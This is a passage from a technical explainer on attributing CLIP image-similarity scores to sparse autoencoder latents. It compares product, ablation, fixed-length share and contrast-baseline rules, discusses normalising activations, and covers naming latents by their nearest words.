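The cells add up to the dot product, 7. A same-latent term on the diagonal contributes 6, and a cross term between A's latent 2 and B's latent 1 contributes 1. The squared length of A is 9 + 1 + 2 × 3 × 1 × 0.5 = 13, and that of B is 4 + 4 = 8. The cosine is therefore 7/√104, or 0.686.

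*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) builds a similar table for CLIP's inputs, with a cell for each pair of image and caption parts. Because CLIP's encoders are nonlinear, computing the cells requires integrating gradients along the path from a reference input to the real one. With an SAE on the final embedding, computing them requires only multiplication.

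### Overlap of the top latents

The simplest way to explain the similarity is to list the strongest latents of each image and mark the ones they share. Zaigrajew and colleagues do this with the top eight concepts of their police-car photos. In the three-latent example, the list would contain only latent 1.

A list of the strongest shared latents doesn't show how much each one contributes to the similarity score, and its length is arbitrary. Suppose two images share one latent with an activation of 5 in both and twenty latents with an activation of 2 in both. The same-latent terms add up to 25 + 20 × 4 = 105. A list of eight would include the strong latent and seven of the weaker ones, which together contribute 53, about half the total. The reader would probably take the strong latent for the main reason, although it contributes less than a quarter.

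A list of shared latents omits a latent that ranks first in one image and ninth in the other. It also omits every cross term, because a cross term pairs two different latents. In the collage case above, the list would have no entry for the resemblance between the truck and the car. It also leaves out the mean and the residual, and it can't show that something lowers the similarity score.

A list of latents is more useful when it includes an amount for each one. Park and colleagues showed people a query and two passages, each with its latents, their descriptions and their frequency-adjusted activations, and asked which passage the search model would rank higher. People were right 90% to 94% of the time. In two of the three versions of the task, one passage came from the model's top thousand and the other from outside it, which is a coarser comparison than first place against second. But people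 were still right 90% of the time when both passages came from the top thousand.

### Product of activations

Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues (2026), in *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?*, compare the activations directly, without going back to the embeddings. Their measure, Conceptual Similarity or CSIM, is the cosine between the two lists of activations:

CSIM(A, B) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

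where ‖a‖ is the square root of a₁² + a₂² + …, and likewise for b. Decoder directions don't appear in it, and neither do the mean or the residual. Each latent's share is its product aᵢbᵢ divided by the two lengths, and the shares add up exactly to CSIM. In the example, CSIM is 6/√80, or 0.671, and all of it comes from latent 1.

As alternatives to these products, the paper suggests looking at the differences aᵢ − bᵢ or comparing how the latents rank in each image, and it leaves the best strategy to future work. Differences are better suited to explaining why two images are dissimilar. In the example, latents 1 and 2 both have a difference of 1, although latent 1 accounts for nearly all of the similarity. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues later used the products as a baseline for their own method.

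CSIM is meant as a standalone similarity measure, and users can adjust it by giving each latent a weight. Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues tried this on fashion photos with embeddings from DINOv3, a model trained on images alone. Pairs of a long-sleeved and a short-sleeved garment had an average CSIM of 0.50. Setting the sleeve latents' weights to zero raised the average to 0.59, and keeping only those latents lowered it to 0.09. The product rule makes this easy because setting a latent's weight to zero removes one term from the numerator and leaves the others unchanged.

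The products can mislead when used to explain CLIP's own score. Suppose A activates only a latent for stripes, B activates only a latent for striped shirts, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.9. The embeddings then have a similarity of 0.9, but CSIM is zero. This problem is especially likely with dictionaries made of words, because synonyms have similar text embeddings. Peirone and colleagues rotate their word vectors in GRACE, but the rotation preserves all the angles between words, so the cross terms between synonyms remain.

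A second problem is that products of activations are never negative. After centring, the dot product of two embeddings averages zero over all pairs in the collection. The same-latent terms average ā₁² + ā₂² + …, where āᵢ is the average activation of latent i. This sum is positive, so the other terms must average to its negative. For a typical unrelated pair, a list of same-latent products therefore shows positive terms but omits the negative ones that cancel them, which suggests a similarity that isn't there. Most of the positive total comes from dense latents. A latent with an activation of 5 in every image contributes 25 to every pair, while one that reaches 5 in one image out of a hundred and is zero in the rest contributes an average of 0.0025.

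Ignoring cross terms may still be acceptable for search. Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues (2025), in *The Future is Sparse*, use an SAE to compress embeddings for a recommendation service, with 32 active latents out of 4,096. They write the cosine of two reconstructions as

aᵀKb / (√(aᵀKa) √(bᵀKb))

where K is a table of all the products dᵢ · dⱼ. Replacing K with a table that has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere gives the CSIM formula. The version with K is slower but gave the best balance of accuracy and size in their offline tests. In a live test they used the fast version, without K. It raised the click rate by 3.44% over an older model, compared with 4.86% for the uncompressed embeddings. That gap combines the missing cross terms with the SAE's reconstruction error, and a recommendation only has to be good enough to click. An explanation of a particular score has less room for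 error.

The product rule is exact when the system itself compares activations. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) builds such a classifier, called EZPC. It multiplies CLIP's image and class-name embeddings by a learned matrix with a column for each concept phrase, such as "has feathers", and classifies by the dot product of the results. The concepts' contributions therefore add up to EZPC's score, but that score differs from CLIP's. On ImageNet's thousand classes, a combined accuracy measure was 0.530 for CLIP and 0.481 for EZPC. Training can bring EZPC's predictions closer to CLIP's, but at the strongest settings unrelated concepts appeared in the explanations.

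### Symmetric ablation

Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues remove each latent from one image at a time and add the two changes in similarity. For a similarity function f, the importance of latent i is

Δᵢ = [f(x, y) − f(x − aᵢdᵢ, y)] + [f(x, y) − f(x, y − bᵢdᵢ)]

The method is symmetric because swapping the two images doesn't change the result. A latent that is active in only one image can still have nonzero importance.

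If f is the dot product and the latents reconstruct both embeddings exactly, the importances add up to twice the score. The proof is short. The first bracket is

x · y − (x − aᵢdᵢ) · y = aᵢ(dᵢ · y)

and the second is bᵢ(dᵢ · x) by the same step. Summing over all latents gives

Σᵢ Δᵢ = (Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ) · y + (Σᵢ bᵢdᵢ) · x

If reconstruction is exact, the first sum in brackets is x and the second is y, so the total is x · y + y · x = 2(x · y). Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues call this the completeness theorem.

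The table for the three-latent example gives the same result without algebra. Removing latent 1 from A deletes the first row, which sums to 6. Removing it from B deletes the first column, which sums to 7, so its importance is 13. Latent 2's row sums to 1 and its column to 0, so its importance is 1. Latent 3's importance is 0. The importances sum to 14, twice the table's total of 7, because each cell is counted once in its row and once in its column.

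Halving each importance therefore divides the dot product among the latents, giving shares of 6.5, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 7. In general, a latent's share is its same-latent term plus half of every cross term that includes it. This share is also the latent's Shapley value, which in game theory is the effect of adding a player, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are latents, and each is added to both images at once.

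Splitting the cross terms equally is a convention. The cross term of 1 in the example disappears if either A's latent 2 or B's latent 1 is removed. Editing only A would credit the latents with 6, 1 and 0, and editing only B would credit them with 7, 0 and 0. Both divisions add up to 7. If cross terms make up much of a score, it is clearer to show the largest ones as pairs, such as "truck in A with car in B". *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) similarly argues that a map with one number per input region misses the interactions between regions, and cites user studies in support.

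Subtracting aᵢdᵢ also leaves some of what the latent stood for in the embedding. After losing latent 1, for example, image A still contains d₂, which points partly along d₁. Overlap affects the encoder as well, because it has to detect a latent while ignoring its neighbours. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds an average cosine of only 0.57 between the encoder and decoder vectors of the same latent in SAEs for text embeddings, and lower values for latents with close neighbours. A latent's importance therefore measures the effect of removing the amount that the SAE assigned to it, rather than the effect of removing the concept completely.

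### Cosine similarity and vector length

The completeness theorem covers the dot product, but search engines usually rank by cosine. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues also apply their formula to cosine, with quite different results, because removing a latent changes the vector's length as well as the dot product.

Only B has latent 3. Removing it leaves the dot product at 7, since A has nothing along d₃, but B's length falls from √8 to 2, so the cosine rises from 0.686 to 7/(2√13), or 0.971. Its importance is therefore about −0.28, meaning that it lowers the similarity. Latent 2 has an importance of −0.02. Removing it from A lowers the dot product from 7 to 6 but shortens A by a slightly larger proportion. Removing latent 1 from A lowers the cosine by 0.333, and removing it from B lowers the cosine by 0.686, so its importance is 1.02. The three importances add up to 0.71, while twice the score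 is 1.37.

An approximation shows what the cosine version rewards. Suppose both embeddings have length 1 and cosine c, the directions are perpendicular, and each latent is a small part of the whole. Then

Δᵢ ≈ 2aᵢbᵢ − (c/2)(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)

The first part is what the dot product would give. The second part is a penalty for the length the latent takes up, even if the latent is active in only one image. With c = 0.6, a latent contributes negatively when its activation in one image is less than about 15% of its activation in the other. The approximation's sum over all latents is c, half of what the dot product gives.

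Negative values can be useful. If B's latent 3 stands for snow and A is a summer photo, a negative value for that latent means the two images would be more similar without the snow. But when some values are negative, they are no longer shares of the score, so they can't be used to say that a latent "accounts for 40%" of a cosine.

Anyone who needs shares can keep the original lengths fixed. They divide the dot-product importances by 2‖x‖‖y‖:

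share of latent i = [aᵢ(dᵢ · y) + bᵢ(dᵢ · x)] / (2‖x‖‖y‖)

For the example, this gives 0.637, 0.049 and 0, which add up to 0.686. In practice, this means scaling each embedding to length 1 once and not rescaling it after removing part of it.

Dropping the division by length would change the score, since a raw dot product favours long vectors. The lengths carry some information, as Levi and Gilboa found that CLIP's longest MSCOCO embeddings belong to unusual captions, such as "I am not sure what this image is". The lengths of centred image embeddings vary little (mean 7.59, standard deviation 0.44, or about 6%), so ranking them by dot product or by cosine should give mostly the same order, except when the scores are close.

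### Adding the mean

The example so far has assumed centred embeddings, which have no common mean. Adding the same vector m to both embeddings, with a squared length of 20 and perpendicular to all three directions, raises the dot product from 7 to 27. The squared lengths become 33 and 28, and the cosine rises to 27/√924, or 0.888. Of the new dot product, 20 comes from m and belongs to no latent.

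| Rule | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of activations | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| CSIM | 0.671 | 0 | 0 | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| Ablation, dot product | 13 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Ablation, cosine | 1.019 | −0.021 | −0.284 | 0.714 | 0.686 |
| Shares with fixed lengths | 0.637 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| Ablation, dot product, with mean | 13 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 27 |
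| Ablation, cosine, with mean | 0.200 | −0.024 | −0.071 | 0.104 | 0.888 |

The dot-product importances stay at 13, 1 and 0, but their sum of 14 is now far below twice the score, which is 54. The missing 40 is the mean's own importance. It can have its own line in the explanation, as if it were one more latent. With a mean and residuals, the importances of the latents in general fall short of 2(x · y) by

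(m + r) · y + (m + s) · x

Under cosine, the importance of latent 1 drops from 1.02 to 0.20, although the two photos share exactly as much of that latent as before. The large common vector keeps their embeddings pointing in similar directions even if a single latent changes. This makes cosine importances hard to compare between models, or between centred and uncentred embeddings of the same model. CSIM doesn't change, because it uses only the activations.

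A real mean won't be perpendicular to every latent. Since y contains m, the term aᵢ(dᵢ · y) includes aᵢ(dᵢ · m), so part of a latent's share of the score comes from pointing towards the average image. Including that part is correct for the uncentred score, because a generic photo is closer to everything, but it may surprise a reader who expects to see what these two photos in particular have in common. Using x − m and y − m in the formula counts that part under the mean instead.

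### Choosing a rule

The shares with fixed lengths are the best choice for a question such as "how much of this score comes from the stripes?", because they add up to the score, include the cross terms, and can use the same embeddings as the search engine. The explanation should list the mean and the residual on separate lines, so that a reader can see, for instance, that 70% of a score is common to all photos. If the search engine ranks by centred cosine, the explanation should divide that score and include a line for b_pre if it isn't zero.

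Cosine ablation suits questions about the effect of removing a feature, such as whether two products would still match without the logo. Each score is the drop in cosine similarity after a specific edit to an embedding, and a negative drop marks a difference that keeps the images apart. The drops for the two images are better reported separately, because their sum doesn't correspond to any single edit. Removing two latents together can also have a different effect from the sum of their separate drops, so a question about both a logo and its background colour requires a calculation with both removed.

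The product of activations is right for a system that ranks by activations, such as CSIM or the sparse CLIP model of Qin and colleagues. For ordinary CLIP embeddings, it works as a shortcut if the cross terms are small. One can check this by computing Σ aᵢbᵢ for a few thousand pairs and comparing it with the dot product of the reconstructions without b_pre. The shortcut is unreliable if the two often differ by more than the gaps between the scores of neighbouring search results. An overlap list is enough for browsing, when the user only wants a hint about what to look at and nobody will act on the order of the entries.

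Questions about ranking have a simpler answer than questions about a single pair. Suppose the query x has two results, y and y′, with all embeddings scaled to length 1 before the SAE's preprocessing. The difference between their scores is

x · y − x · y′ = Σᵢ (bᵢ − b′ᵢ)(dᵢ · x) + x · (s − s′)

The mean cancels because both results contain it. There are also no cross terms to split, because the formula compares each latent of a result with the whole query. If the Irish police car scores 0.03 higher than the British one, the formula divides that 0.03 among the latents on which the two results differ, leaving a remainder for whatever the SAE missed.

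## Normalising activations and selecting the dominant latents

The latents with the largest activations in two photos are often not the ones a person would give as the reason for the match. This table gives illustrative numbers for three latents active in both photo A and photo B.

| Latent | Activation in A | Activation in B | Maximum in the collection | Images in which it is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
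| P, "outdoor photo" | 6 | 5 | 8 | 90% |
| Q, "police car" | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.5% |
| R, "yellow" | 3 | 2.5 | 12 | 8% |

The products of the activations are 30 for P, 7.5 for R and 3.6 for Q. This order correctly reflects how much each latent adds to the dot product. But nine out of ten images activate P, so it hardly explains why A matched B in particular. Q ranks last, although both photos activate it nearly as strongly as any image does. Ranking Q higher requires rescaling the activations, and the choice of scale determines which latents count as dominant.

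### What the size of an activation means

When decoder directions have length 1, a latent's activation shows how much it adds to the reconstruction. But activations can't be compared across latents to judge how clearly a photo shows something, because each latent has a different maximum. An activation of 2 is 80% of the maximum for "police car" but 17% for "yellow".

The scale of activations also varies between SAEs, so a threshold that works for one can be useless for another. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) builds image classifiers on the latents of CLIP SAEs. For a photo of a ball pit, it describes activations of 0.09 for "colourful", 0.09 for "fence" and 0.06 for "spheres" as high. Activations can exceed 15 in the SAEs of Zaigrajew and colleagues, probably partly because their preprocessing scales embeddings to an average length of 27.7.

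Zaigrajew and colleagues plotted the non-zero activations of SAEs with 6,144 latents on ImageNet's validation images. In the Matryoshka SAE, many values are small, and between 5 and 10 the count falls by a roughly constant factor with each further unit of activation. Drawing on earlier work on a language model, they hold that the small values serve reconstruction rather than meaning. Even if this is right on average, it doesn't justify one cut-off for all latents. For example, discarding everything below 2 would remove "police car" from photo B.

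Activations above 15 are rare. The Matryoshka SAE with reverse weighting produced 21 on the 50,000 validation images. For an embedding of average length, a latent with an activation of 15 accounts for about 29% of the squared length (15²/27.7²) if its direction is perpendicular to the rest. The images with the highest activations often show a single concept and little else.

A high activation doesn't guarantee a clear meaning, though. In that Matryoshka SAE, 8 of the 21 cases involved a latent whose name passed the researchers' checks, compared with 8 of 12 for TopK with k = 256 and 6 of 113 with k = 32. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that a strict limit on active latents makes the SAE combine several concepts in one latent. They also write that TopK SAEs with k up to 128 have more activations above 15 than the others, but their counts support this only for k = 32, since there were 18 with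 k = 64 and three with k = 128.

Their remedy for very large values is soft-capping:

ẑ = c · tanh(z / c)

The decoder then uses ẑ in place of z, and no activation can exceed the cap c. Small values hardly change. With a cap of 15, an activation of 3 becomes 2.96, while 15 becomes 11.4 and 30 becomes 14.5. In the Matryoshka SAE with 6,144 latents and reverse weighting, soft-capping raised CKNNA, which measures how well activations preserve neighbours, from 0.809 to 0.839, but unexplained variance also rose from 0.7% to 1.0%. With 12,288 latents, soft-capping reduced the number of dead latents from 124 to 66 under reverse weighting and from 491 to 172 under uniform weighting.

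Better neighbour agreement is reason enough to try soft-capping, but soft-capping doesn't put latents on a common scale. With a cap of 15, the maximum for "yellow" would fall from 12 to about 10, while the maximum for "police car" would stay close to 2.5. When dividing a similarity score among the latents of a soft-capped SAE, ẑ is the right value to use because it multiplies the decoder direction.

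### Ways to rescale

The mildest correction multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction:

aᵢ‖dᵢ‖

This favours latents that add the most length to the embedding. It has no effect on SAEs with unit-length directions, such as those of Zaigrajew and colleagues.

Another option divides each activation by the latent's maximum Mᵢ, which turns the product for a pair into

aᵢbᵢ / Mᵢ²

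This gives 0.58 for Q, 0.47 for P and 0.05 for R. It favours latents that are close to their own ceiling in both images, even if they are common or add little to the score. P stays high because ordinary outdoor photos also come close to its ceiling.

A maximum also depends on a single image. If one odd photo activated Q at 5.0, Q's result would drop from 0.58 to 0.14, well below P's. A high percentile is more stable, but it must be computed over non-zero activations only. Q is inactive in 99.5% of images, so its 99th percentile over all images is zero and can't be used as a divisor.

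A z-score measures how unusual an activation is for its latent:

(aᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where μᵢ is the latent's average over all images and σᵢ its standard deviation. This favours rare latents strongly. Suppose a latent is either zero or at one fixed value and is active in a share p of images. Its z-score when active is then √((1 − p)/p), which comes to 14.1 for a latent as rare as Q, 3.4 for one like R and 0.33 for one like P.

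Multiplying z-scores can rank a latent highly because both photos lack it. When the latent with p = 90% is inactive, its z-score is −3, so two photos that both lack it get a product of 9, while two photos that both have it get 0.11. Two kitchen photos in a mostly outdoor collection do share something unusual, but a reader who sees "outdoor photo" at the top of the list will think the method is broken. The list should either show the latent as "not outdoor" or include only latents active in both photos.

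Dividing by the image's total activation gives the latent's share of that total:

aᵢ / (a₁ + a₂ + …)

Normalising helps when comparing one latent across images whose totals differ. It can't change the order of the latents for a given pair, because every product is divided by the same number. The CSIM measure of Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues has the same limitation, so a common latent with large activations still dominates its result.

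Down-weighting by frequency multiplies the product by the logarithm of the inverse frequency:

aᵢbᵢ log(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of images in which the latent is active. Keyword search does something similar, so that a match on "the" counts for much less than a match on "carburettor". *Latent Terms* (2026) makes the connection explicit for text-search models, treating their SAE latents as a vocabulary ready for BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. With natural logarithms, Q gets 19.1, R gets 18.9 and P gets 3.2. A latent that is active in every image gets zero.

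Q would lose its lead over R if it were active in 0.6% of images instead of 0.5%, because its score would drop to 18.4. In a sample of 1,000 images, that change in frequency is one image. Estimating frequencies therefore requires a large sample, and latents with scores this close are better treated as tied.

A latent's measured frequency also depends on what counts as "active". *The Deepfake Detective* (2025), which applies SAEs to a detector of faked images, defines activation frequency as the share of images in which a latent is significantly active, not merely non-zero. In the Matryoshka SAE with 6,144 latents and reverse weighting, 17% of all activations are non-zero, so the average latent is non-zero in 17% of images. If many of these activations only serve reconstruction, counting them would make a rare concept look common. Counting a latent as active only when it exceeds, say, a tenth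 of a high percentile of its own activations avoids most of this overcounting.

### What studies of CLIP use

Lists of concepts usually use raw activations. Zaigrajew and colleagues list the top eight concepts of each police-car photo without describing any rescaling beyond the unit-length directions. Rao and colleagues also report raw activations. Their classifiers multiply each activation by a learned weight to get its contribution to a class, so training determines how much a unit of each latent counts, whereas a similarity score has no such weights.

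In one test, *Discover-then-Name* compares its concepts with the labelled attributes of a collection of scene photos. This requires deciding whether each concept is present in each photo, so the paper uses held-out images to find a separate threshold for each concept.

Division by the maximum appears in the work of Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, which covers both CLIP and SigLIP. They rescale each latent's activations to run from 0 to 1:

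ã = (a − min) / (max − min)

For each latent, image similarity is averaged over all pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of the latent's rescaled activations on the two images. This average shows whether the images that activate the latent resemble one another, but it doesn't rank latents for a particular pair.

The rescaling usually has no effect on their result either. A latent that is inactive in at least one image has a minimum of zero, so every weight contains the same factor 1/max². This factor cancels when the weighted sum is divided by the sum of the weights. Their formula is therefore not evidence that dividing by the maximum explains a match well.

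### Dense latents

A dense latent is active in a large share of all images. P. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues appear to have found one when they explained why a striped shirt and a striped blouse are close in DINOv3's embedding space. Their SAE had 1,500 latents and was trained on clothing photos. The top latent represented stripes, and three others in the top five represented the neckline, shirt patterns and curves. The remaining one, c1245, seemed to respond to the contrast between a garment and its background. Contrast was also among the main reasons a group of striped T-shirts matched a query.

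The background contrast that c1245 represents did contribute to the similarity, so ranking it highly isn't a calculation error. But the researchers describe such background concepts as ubiquitous, and a shopper who asks why two shirts match won't learn much from a property that most of the catalogue shares. They attribute the problem to DINOv3's lack of fashion-specific training, and suggest fine-tuning the model, removing the latent's contribution from the similarity, or normalising by how uniformly a concept occurs. The first two change the search results, while normalisation changes only the explanation. If background contrast is pushing bad matches up the results, normalising would therefore hide the fault without fixing it.

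Researchers have also suspected that dense latents are artefacts of SAE training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models. They removed the subspace that the dense latents span and trained new SAEs on what was left. Few dense latents emerged, which suggests that the density comes from the model's own representations. Some of the original dense latents had identifiable roles, such as tracking a word's position or part of speech.

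Sun and colleagues also found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with opposite directions, which together encode one axis. If an image SAE has such pairs, two photos on opposite sides of the axis activate different latents, and the cross term between those latents lowers the similarity. A list of products would omit this cross term under any normalisation, but the fixed-length shares include it.

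Position and part of speech have no direct counterpart in a CLIP image embedding, so we can't infer what dense latents mean there from the language-model results. Looking at the images on which these latents are strongest and weakest is safer than deleting them automatically. An explanation for users can put them on a separate line, such as "common to most photos in this collection: 0.12".

### Rare and noisy latents

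Dividing by the maximum can cause the opposite error. Suppose a fourth latent, N, has a maximum activation of 0.2 in the collection and activations of 0.18 and 0.17 in the two photos. Its raw product is 0.03, a thousandth of P's. After division by the squared maximum, it scores 0.77 and ranks first, above "police car", although removing it would barely change the similarity. Each image has more than a thousand active latents, so a few are likely to be close to a very low maximum.

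Frequency weighting is less prone to this because logarithms grow slowly. Even if N were active in only one image in 100,000, it would score 0.35, far below the other three. Z-scores are much more prone to it. In the simplified case above, where a latent has only one non-zero value, the product for a latent that rare would be about 100,000.

Statistics for rare latents are also unreliable. A latent active in five images has a maximum drawn from only five values. If A and B are among those images, their own activations influence the scale used to normalise them. The maximum, percentile or frequency should come from a large reference set that excludes the pair.

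A simple safeguard is to first discard every latent whose contribution falls below a minimum share of the score, then rank the rest by a normalised measure. The first step would remove N, while Q could still rank at the top in the second. The minimum has to be low enough to keep latents like Q, whose raw contribution is only an eighth of P's.

### Contrast baselines

Frequency is an indirect measure of what sets a pair apart. A contrast baseline measures it directly, by subtracting the contribution that the same latent makes on average in a set of comparison pairs:

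contrast for latent i = contribution to (A, B) − average contribution to the comparison pairs

The result depends heavily on which pairs are used for comparison. Suppose the average activations over the whole collection, zeros included, are 4.5 for P, 0.0075 for Q and 0.24 for R, and that the three directions are perpendicular. For random pairs of images, the average product is then the square of the average activation. Subtracting this average product leaves 9.8 for P, 7.4 for R and 3.6 for Q. P still comes first, partly because A is a stronger outdoor photo than average and would have a large product for P with almost any image.

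Someone who searches with photo A wants to know why B ranked above other images, so A should stay fixed. The baseline for P is then 6 × 4.5 = 27, which leaves only 3.0. R becomes the largest at 6.8, followed by Q at 3.6.

Near misses, the images that scored just too low to appear in the results, give a sharper comparison. Suppose they are yellow taxis and vans photographed outdoors, with average activations of 5.2 for P, 0.1 for Q and 2.4 for R. The contrasts are then −1.2 for P, 3.4 for Q and 0.3 for R, so Q, "police car", is now the clear answer. P is negative because the near misses were, on average, slightly stronger outdoor photos than B, so P reduced B's score advantage over them.

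| Rule | P, "outdoor photo" | Q, "police car" | R, "yellow" | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw product | 30 | 3.6 | 7.5 | P, R, Q |
| Product divided by squared maximum | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.05 | Q, P, R |
| Product times log inverse frequency | 3.2 | 19.1 | 18.9 | Q, R, P |
| Product minus average of random pairs | 9.8 | 3.6 | 7.4 | P, R, Q |
| Product minus average of A with random images | 3.0 | 3.6 | 6.8 | R, Q, P |
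| Product minus average of A with near misses | −1.2 | 3.4 | 0.3 | Q, R, P |

With real latents, the cross terms and the residual have to go in as well. The formula for the difference between two search results, averaged over all the comparison images y′, becomes

x · y − average(x · y′) = Σᵢ (bᵢ − b̄ᵢ)(dᵢ · x) + x · (s − s̄)

Here x is the query, y is the result to explain, and b̄ᵢ and s̄ are the average activation and average residual of the comparison images. The terms add up to B's lead over the average comparison image. This is the contrast baseline's main advantage over frequency weighting, whose results have no total to check against. For example, "police car" might supply 0.05 of a lead of 0.12.

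When the question is why one image was retrieved instead of another, the comparison set can be just the rejected image. The result is exact but may include accidental differences between the two photos, such as a tree in one corner, which averaging over many near misses would smooth out. If the user sees ten results, the images ranked 11 to 50 are a natural comparison set. If these are also police cars, Q will mostly cancel and the list will show finer differences, such as the lettering. This correctly answers a narrower question, so the explanation should specify the comparison set.

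### Where to end the list

The simplest cut-off is a fixed number of latents, such as the five concepts that Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues show per pair. But five latents may account for most of one pair's similarity score and very little of another's.

A coverage rule instead continues until the list accounts for a set part of the total. *Discover-then-Name* counts how many concepts it takes to reach 90% of a class's score and finds that very few can suffice if the user accepts slightly lower accuracy. However, those classifiers were trained with a penalty on large weights, which encouraged them to rely on few concepts. In one experiment, the researchers kept only the five largest weights for each class, so a list of five concepts was complete by construction. Nothing comparable shortens the list for a CLIP similarity, so reaching 90% could take hundreds of latents.

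An experiment by Zaigrajew and colleagues suggests that weaker latents matter more in some SAEs than in others. They rebuilt ImageNet embeddings from an increasing number of each image's strongest activations. Reconstructions from TopK SAEs with k = 32 and k = 64 stopped improving soon after they included as many latents as the SAE had used in training. Reconstructions from the Matryoshka SAEs kept improving, so there is no natural place to cut off a short list of their latents.

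For a list that people will read, a reasonable rule is to rank latents by their contrast and stop once they cover half of B's lead, or at ten latents if that comes first. The list shouldn't end between two nearly equal latents. It should also include a latent only if its contribution is unusual compared with its contributions to the comparison pairs. A threshold that one comparison in a hundred would pass is too loose, because about ten of the 1,050 active latents could pass by chance and fill the whole list. Rare latents pass almost automatically, so the minimum contribution from the two-step method must also apply.

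However the latents are ranked, each should be listed with its share of the actual similarity score. A list of only "police car" and "yellow" may answer the user's question well, but it omits "outdoor photo", which makes up 73% of the sum of the three raw products. Negative contributions should be totalled separately. If three latents contribute 0.30, 0.20 and −0.10 to a score of 0.40, the first two add up to 125% of the score, so a coverage figure based on them would be misleading.

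A complete statement for a pair with a centred cosine of 0.40 might look like this, again with illustrative numbers:

| Part of the score | Amount |
|---|---|
| Five listed latents | +0.14 |
| Other latents that raise the score | +0.36 |
| Latents that lower the score | −0.12 |
| Residual | +0.02 |
| Total | 0.40 |

The five listed latents account for 28% of the latents' total positive contribution to the score (0.14 out of 0.50). The contributions must be fixed-length shares, and if the score is uncentred, the list must also include a separate entry for the common mean.

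## Giving latents names

A latent can be named from its decoder direction, which lies in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, or from the images in which it is active. Comparing the direction with text embeddings is faster and needs no images, but looking at the images can show that a latent has no single meaning.

### The nearest word

*Discover-then-Name* gives each latent the word whose text embedding is closest to its decoder direction:

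1. Choose a vocabulary, in this case the 20,000 most frequent English words.
2. Embed every word w with CLIP's text encoder to get a vector t_w.
3. Compute the cosine of the latent's decoder direction d with every t_w.
4. Assign the word with the highest cosine.

The printed formula has "arg min" in the last step, but the text describes the closest word, so an implementation needs the maximum.

If only one latent is active, the SAE's reconstruction points along that latent's direction, apart from any offset. CLIP's training pulls image embeddings towards the embeddings of their captions, so a direction that stands for one concept should resemble the text embeddings of the words that captions use for it. This only works if the SAE is applied to CLIP's final embedding, because directions from earlier layers aren't in the same space as the text embeddings.

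Many of the names fit well. For example, the latent "asleep" is most active on sleeping animals of various species, in datasets the SAE wasn't trained on. In a user study, people looked at the top images for latents whose cosine with their assigned word was high, intermediate or low. They rated whether each latent's images shared a recognisable concept and, if so, whether the name fitted it. People found the images more consistent when the cosine was higher. Some latents with low cosines didn't seem to stand for any recognisable concept.

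### Which matches to accept

Every latent has a nearest word, even when no word fits, so Zaigrajew and colleagues accept a name only if it passes three checks. They use the single words from SpLiCE's list as their vocabulary and preprocess the word embeddings the same way as in SAE training.

- The cosine between the word and the decoder direction must exceed 0.42.
- The best match must be more than twice as strong as the second best.
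- Each latent keeps only one word, the one with the highest cosine. Otherwise variants such as "bird" and "birdie" could both count.

In the Matryoshka SAE used for the police-car explanation, 140 of the 6,144 latents (2.3%) pass all three checks. The cosine check alone accepts 1,136 matches. Allowing only one word per latent reduces them to 237, which suggests that several words often match the same latent. The ratio check removes another 97.

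This table shows how many latents pass all three checks in each SAE.

| SAE | 6,144 latents | 12,288 latents | 24,576 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.03 | 97 | 31 | 16 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 29 | 19 | 7 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.001 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 32 | 216 | 197 | 203 |
| TopK, k = 64 | 238 | 232 | 238 |
| TopK, k = 128 | 211 | 226 | 231 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 134 | 126 | 127 |
| Matryoshka, reverse weighting | 140 | 132 | 121 |
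| Matryoshka, uniform weighting | 125 | 128 | 98 |

Sparser SAEs generally have more latents with valid names. Quadrupling the dictionary adds at most 20 names and usually reduces the number.

The other 97.7% of the main SAE's latents may still be meaningful. Zaigrajew and colleagues do not rule this out, because the vocabulary contains many words without a visual meaning and many near-synonyms, such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu". A latent for blue might have a cosine of 0.50 with "blue" and 0.45 with "bleu", and so fail the ratio check even though either word would be a good name. The vocabulary also consists of single words, so it has no entry for "striped shirt" or "seen from above".

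The paper is inconsistent about the ratio check. Its definition compares the two best words for one latent, which tests whether the latent has only one plausible name. But one of its examples gives the two best latents for one word, which tests whether the word belongs to only one latent. Anyone who reuses the threshold of 2 has to choose between these versions, and the choice could change the count of 140 considerably.

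### The effect of the SAE's bias

The threshold of 0.42 also depends on whether the SAE's learned offset, b_pre, is subtracted from the word embeddings. Zaigrajew and colleagues first subtracted it and then took each word's highest cosine with any latent. These maxima averaged about 0.1 and reached only 0.15 to 0.2. When they left b_pre in, correct matches scored above 0.42. They also inspected matches by hand and concluded that, for matches scoring about 0.2 with subtraction, the score of roughly 0.5 without it was the appropriate one.

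For a word embedding t and a decoder direction d of length 1, the two cosines are

b_pre kept: (d · t) / ‖t‖

b_pre removed: (d · t − d · b_pre) / ‖t − b_pre‖

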